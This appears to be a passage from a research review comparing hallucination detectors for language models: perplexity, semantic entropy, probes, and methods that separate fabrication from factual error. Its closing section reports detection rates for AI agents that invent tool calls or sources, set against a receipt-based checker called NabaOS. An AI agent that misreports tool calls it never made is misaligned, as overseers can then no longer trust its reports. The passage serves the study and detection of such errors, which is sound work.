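On one small Llama model, semantic entropy took about 444 seconds per 100 examples, including the time to generate the extra answers, while perplexity took 4.5 seconds. Perplexity also had the higher average score on all four models. A developer with access to word probabilities might therefore start with perplexity and resample only for questions where perplexity proves unreliable.

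The case for adding a probe to such a system is less clear. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) argues that a probe's high score doesn't show that it adds anything to a combination of outside signals, such as word probabilities and agreement between samples. Showing that it does would require comparing the probe with a detector that already combines those signals.

### Results by type of error

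No study appears to have measured how well semantic entropy or activation probes detect fabrication separately from factual error. OpenHalDet can't measure this because its judge, GPT-4o-mini, gives the same label to answers that match a known wrong answer and answers that introduce fabricated facts. *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels an answer as hallucinated if it isn't similar enough to the reference. In one of its examples, a model says that Norway hosted the 1948 Winter Olympics, which took place in Switzerland, and this answer gets the same label as one naming an invented country would.

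*HIVE* (2026) uses internal evidence from models that generate text by gradually refining it, and it has separate labels for factual error and fabrication. But it defines fabrication as inventing unsupported content "more substantially", so the two labels differ partly in degree, and a single invented name could count as a factual error. The paper reports how accurately the program assigns these labels only as an auxiliary diagnostic.

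*Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) reports results by type for a method that also needs the supplied document. It separates "baseless" content, which the document doesn't support, from content that conflicts with the document. The method caught a much larger share of the baseless content than of the conflicting content, because its confidence scores for conflicting passages were high and hard to tell from those for faithful text. In the question-answering data, baseless content makes up more than 90% of the hallucinated characters, so a single overall score could look good even if the method missed most of the conflicts. Baseless content can still be true, so the detection rate for it isn't a fabrication rate either.

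*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), a paper on AI agents, provides the most direct comparison for repeated sampling. It gives the share of each type of error that a self-consistency check caught, alongside results for NabaOS, a system that compares an agent's claims with a stored receipt for each tool call.

| Type of error | Self-consistency check | NabaOS |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool call | 38% | 94.2% |
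| Invented source | 48% | 78.4% |
| Wrong fact | 41% | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 52% | 87.6% |

The self-consistency check was no better at catching inventions than at catching ordinary errors. Of these four types, it did worst on invented tool calls, perhaps because an agent that invents a call may report the same one each time. NabaOS did best on invented tool calls, since they have no receipts. NabaOS did worst on invented sources, which it checks by fetching web pages again, because some pages may have changed or become unavailable.
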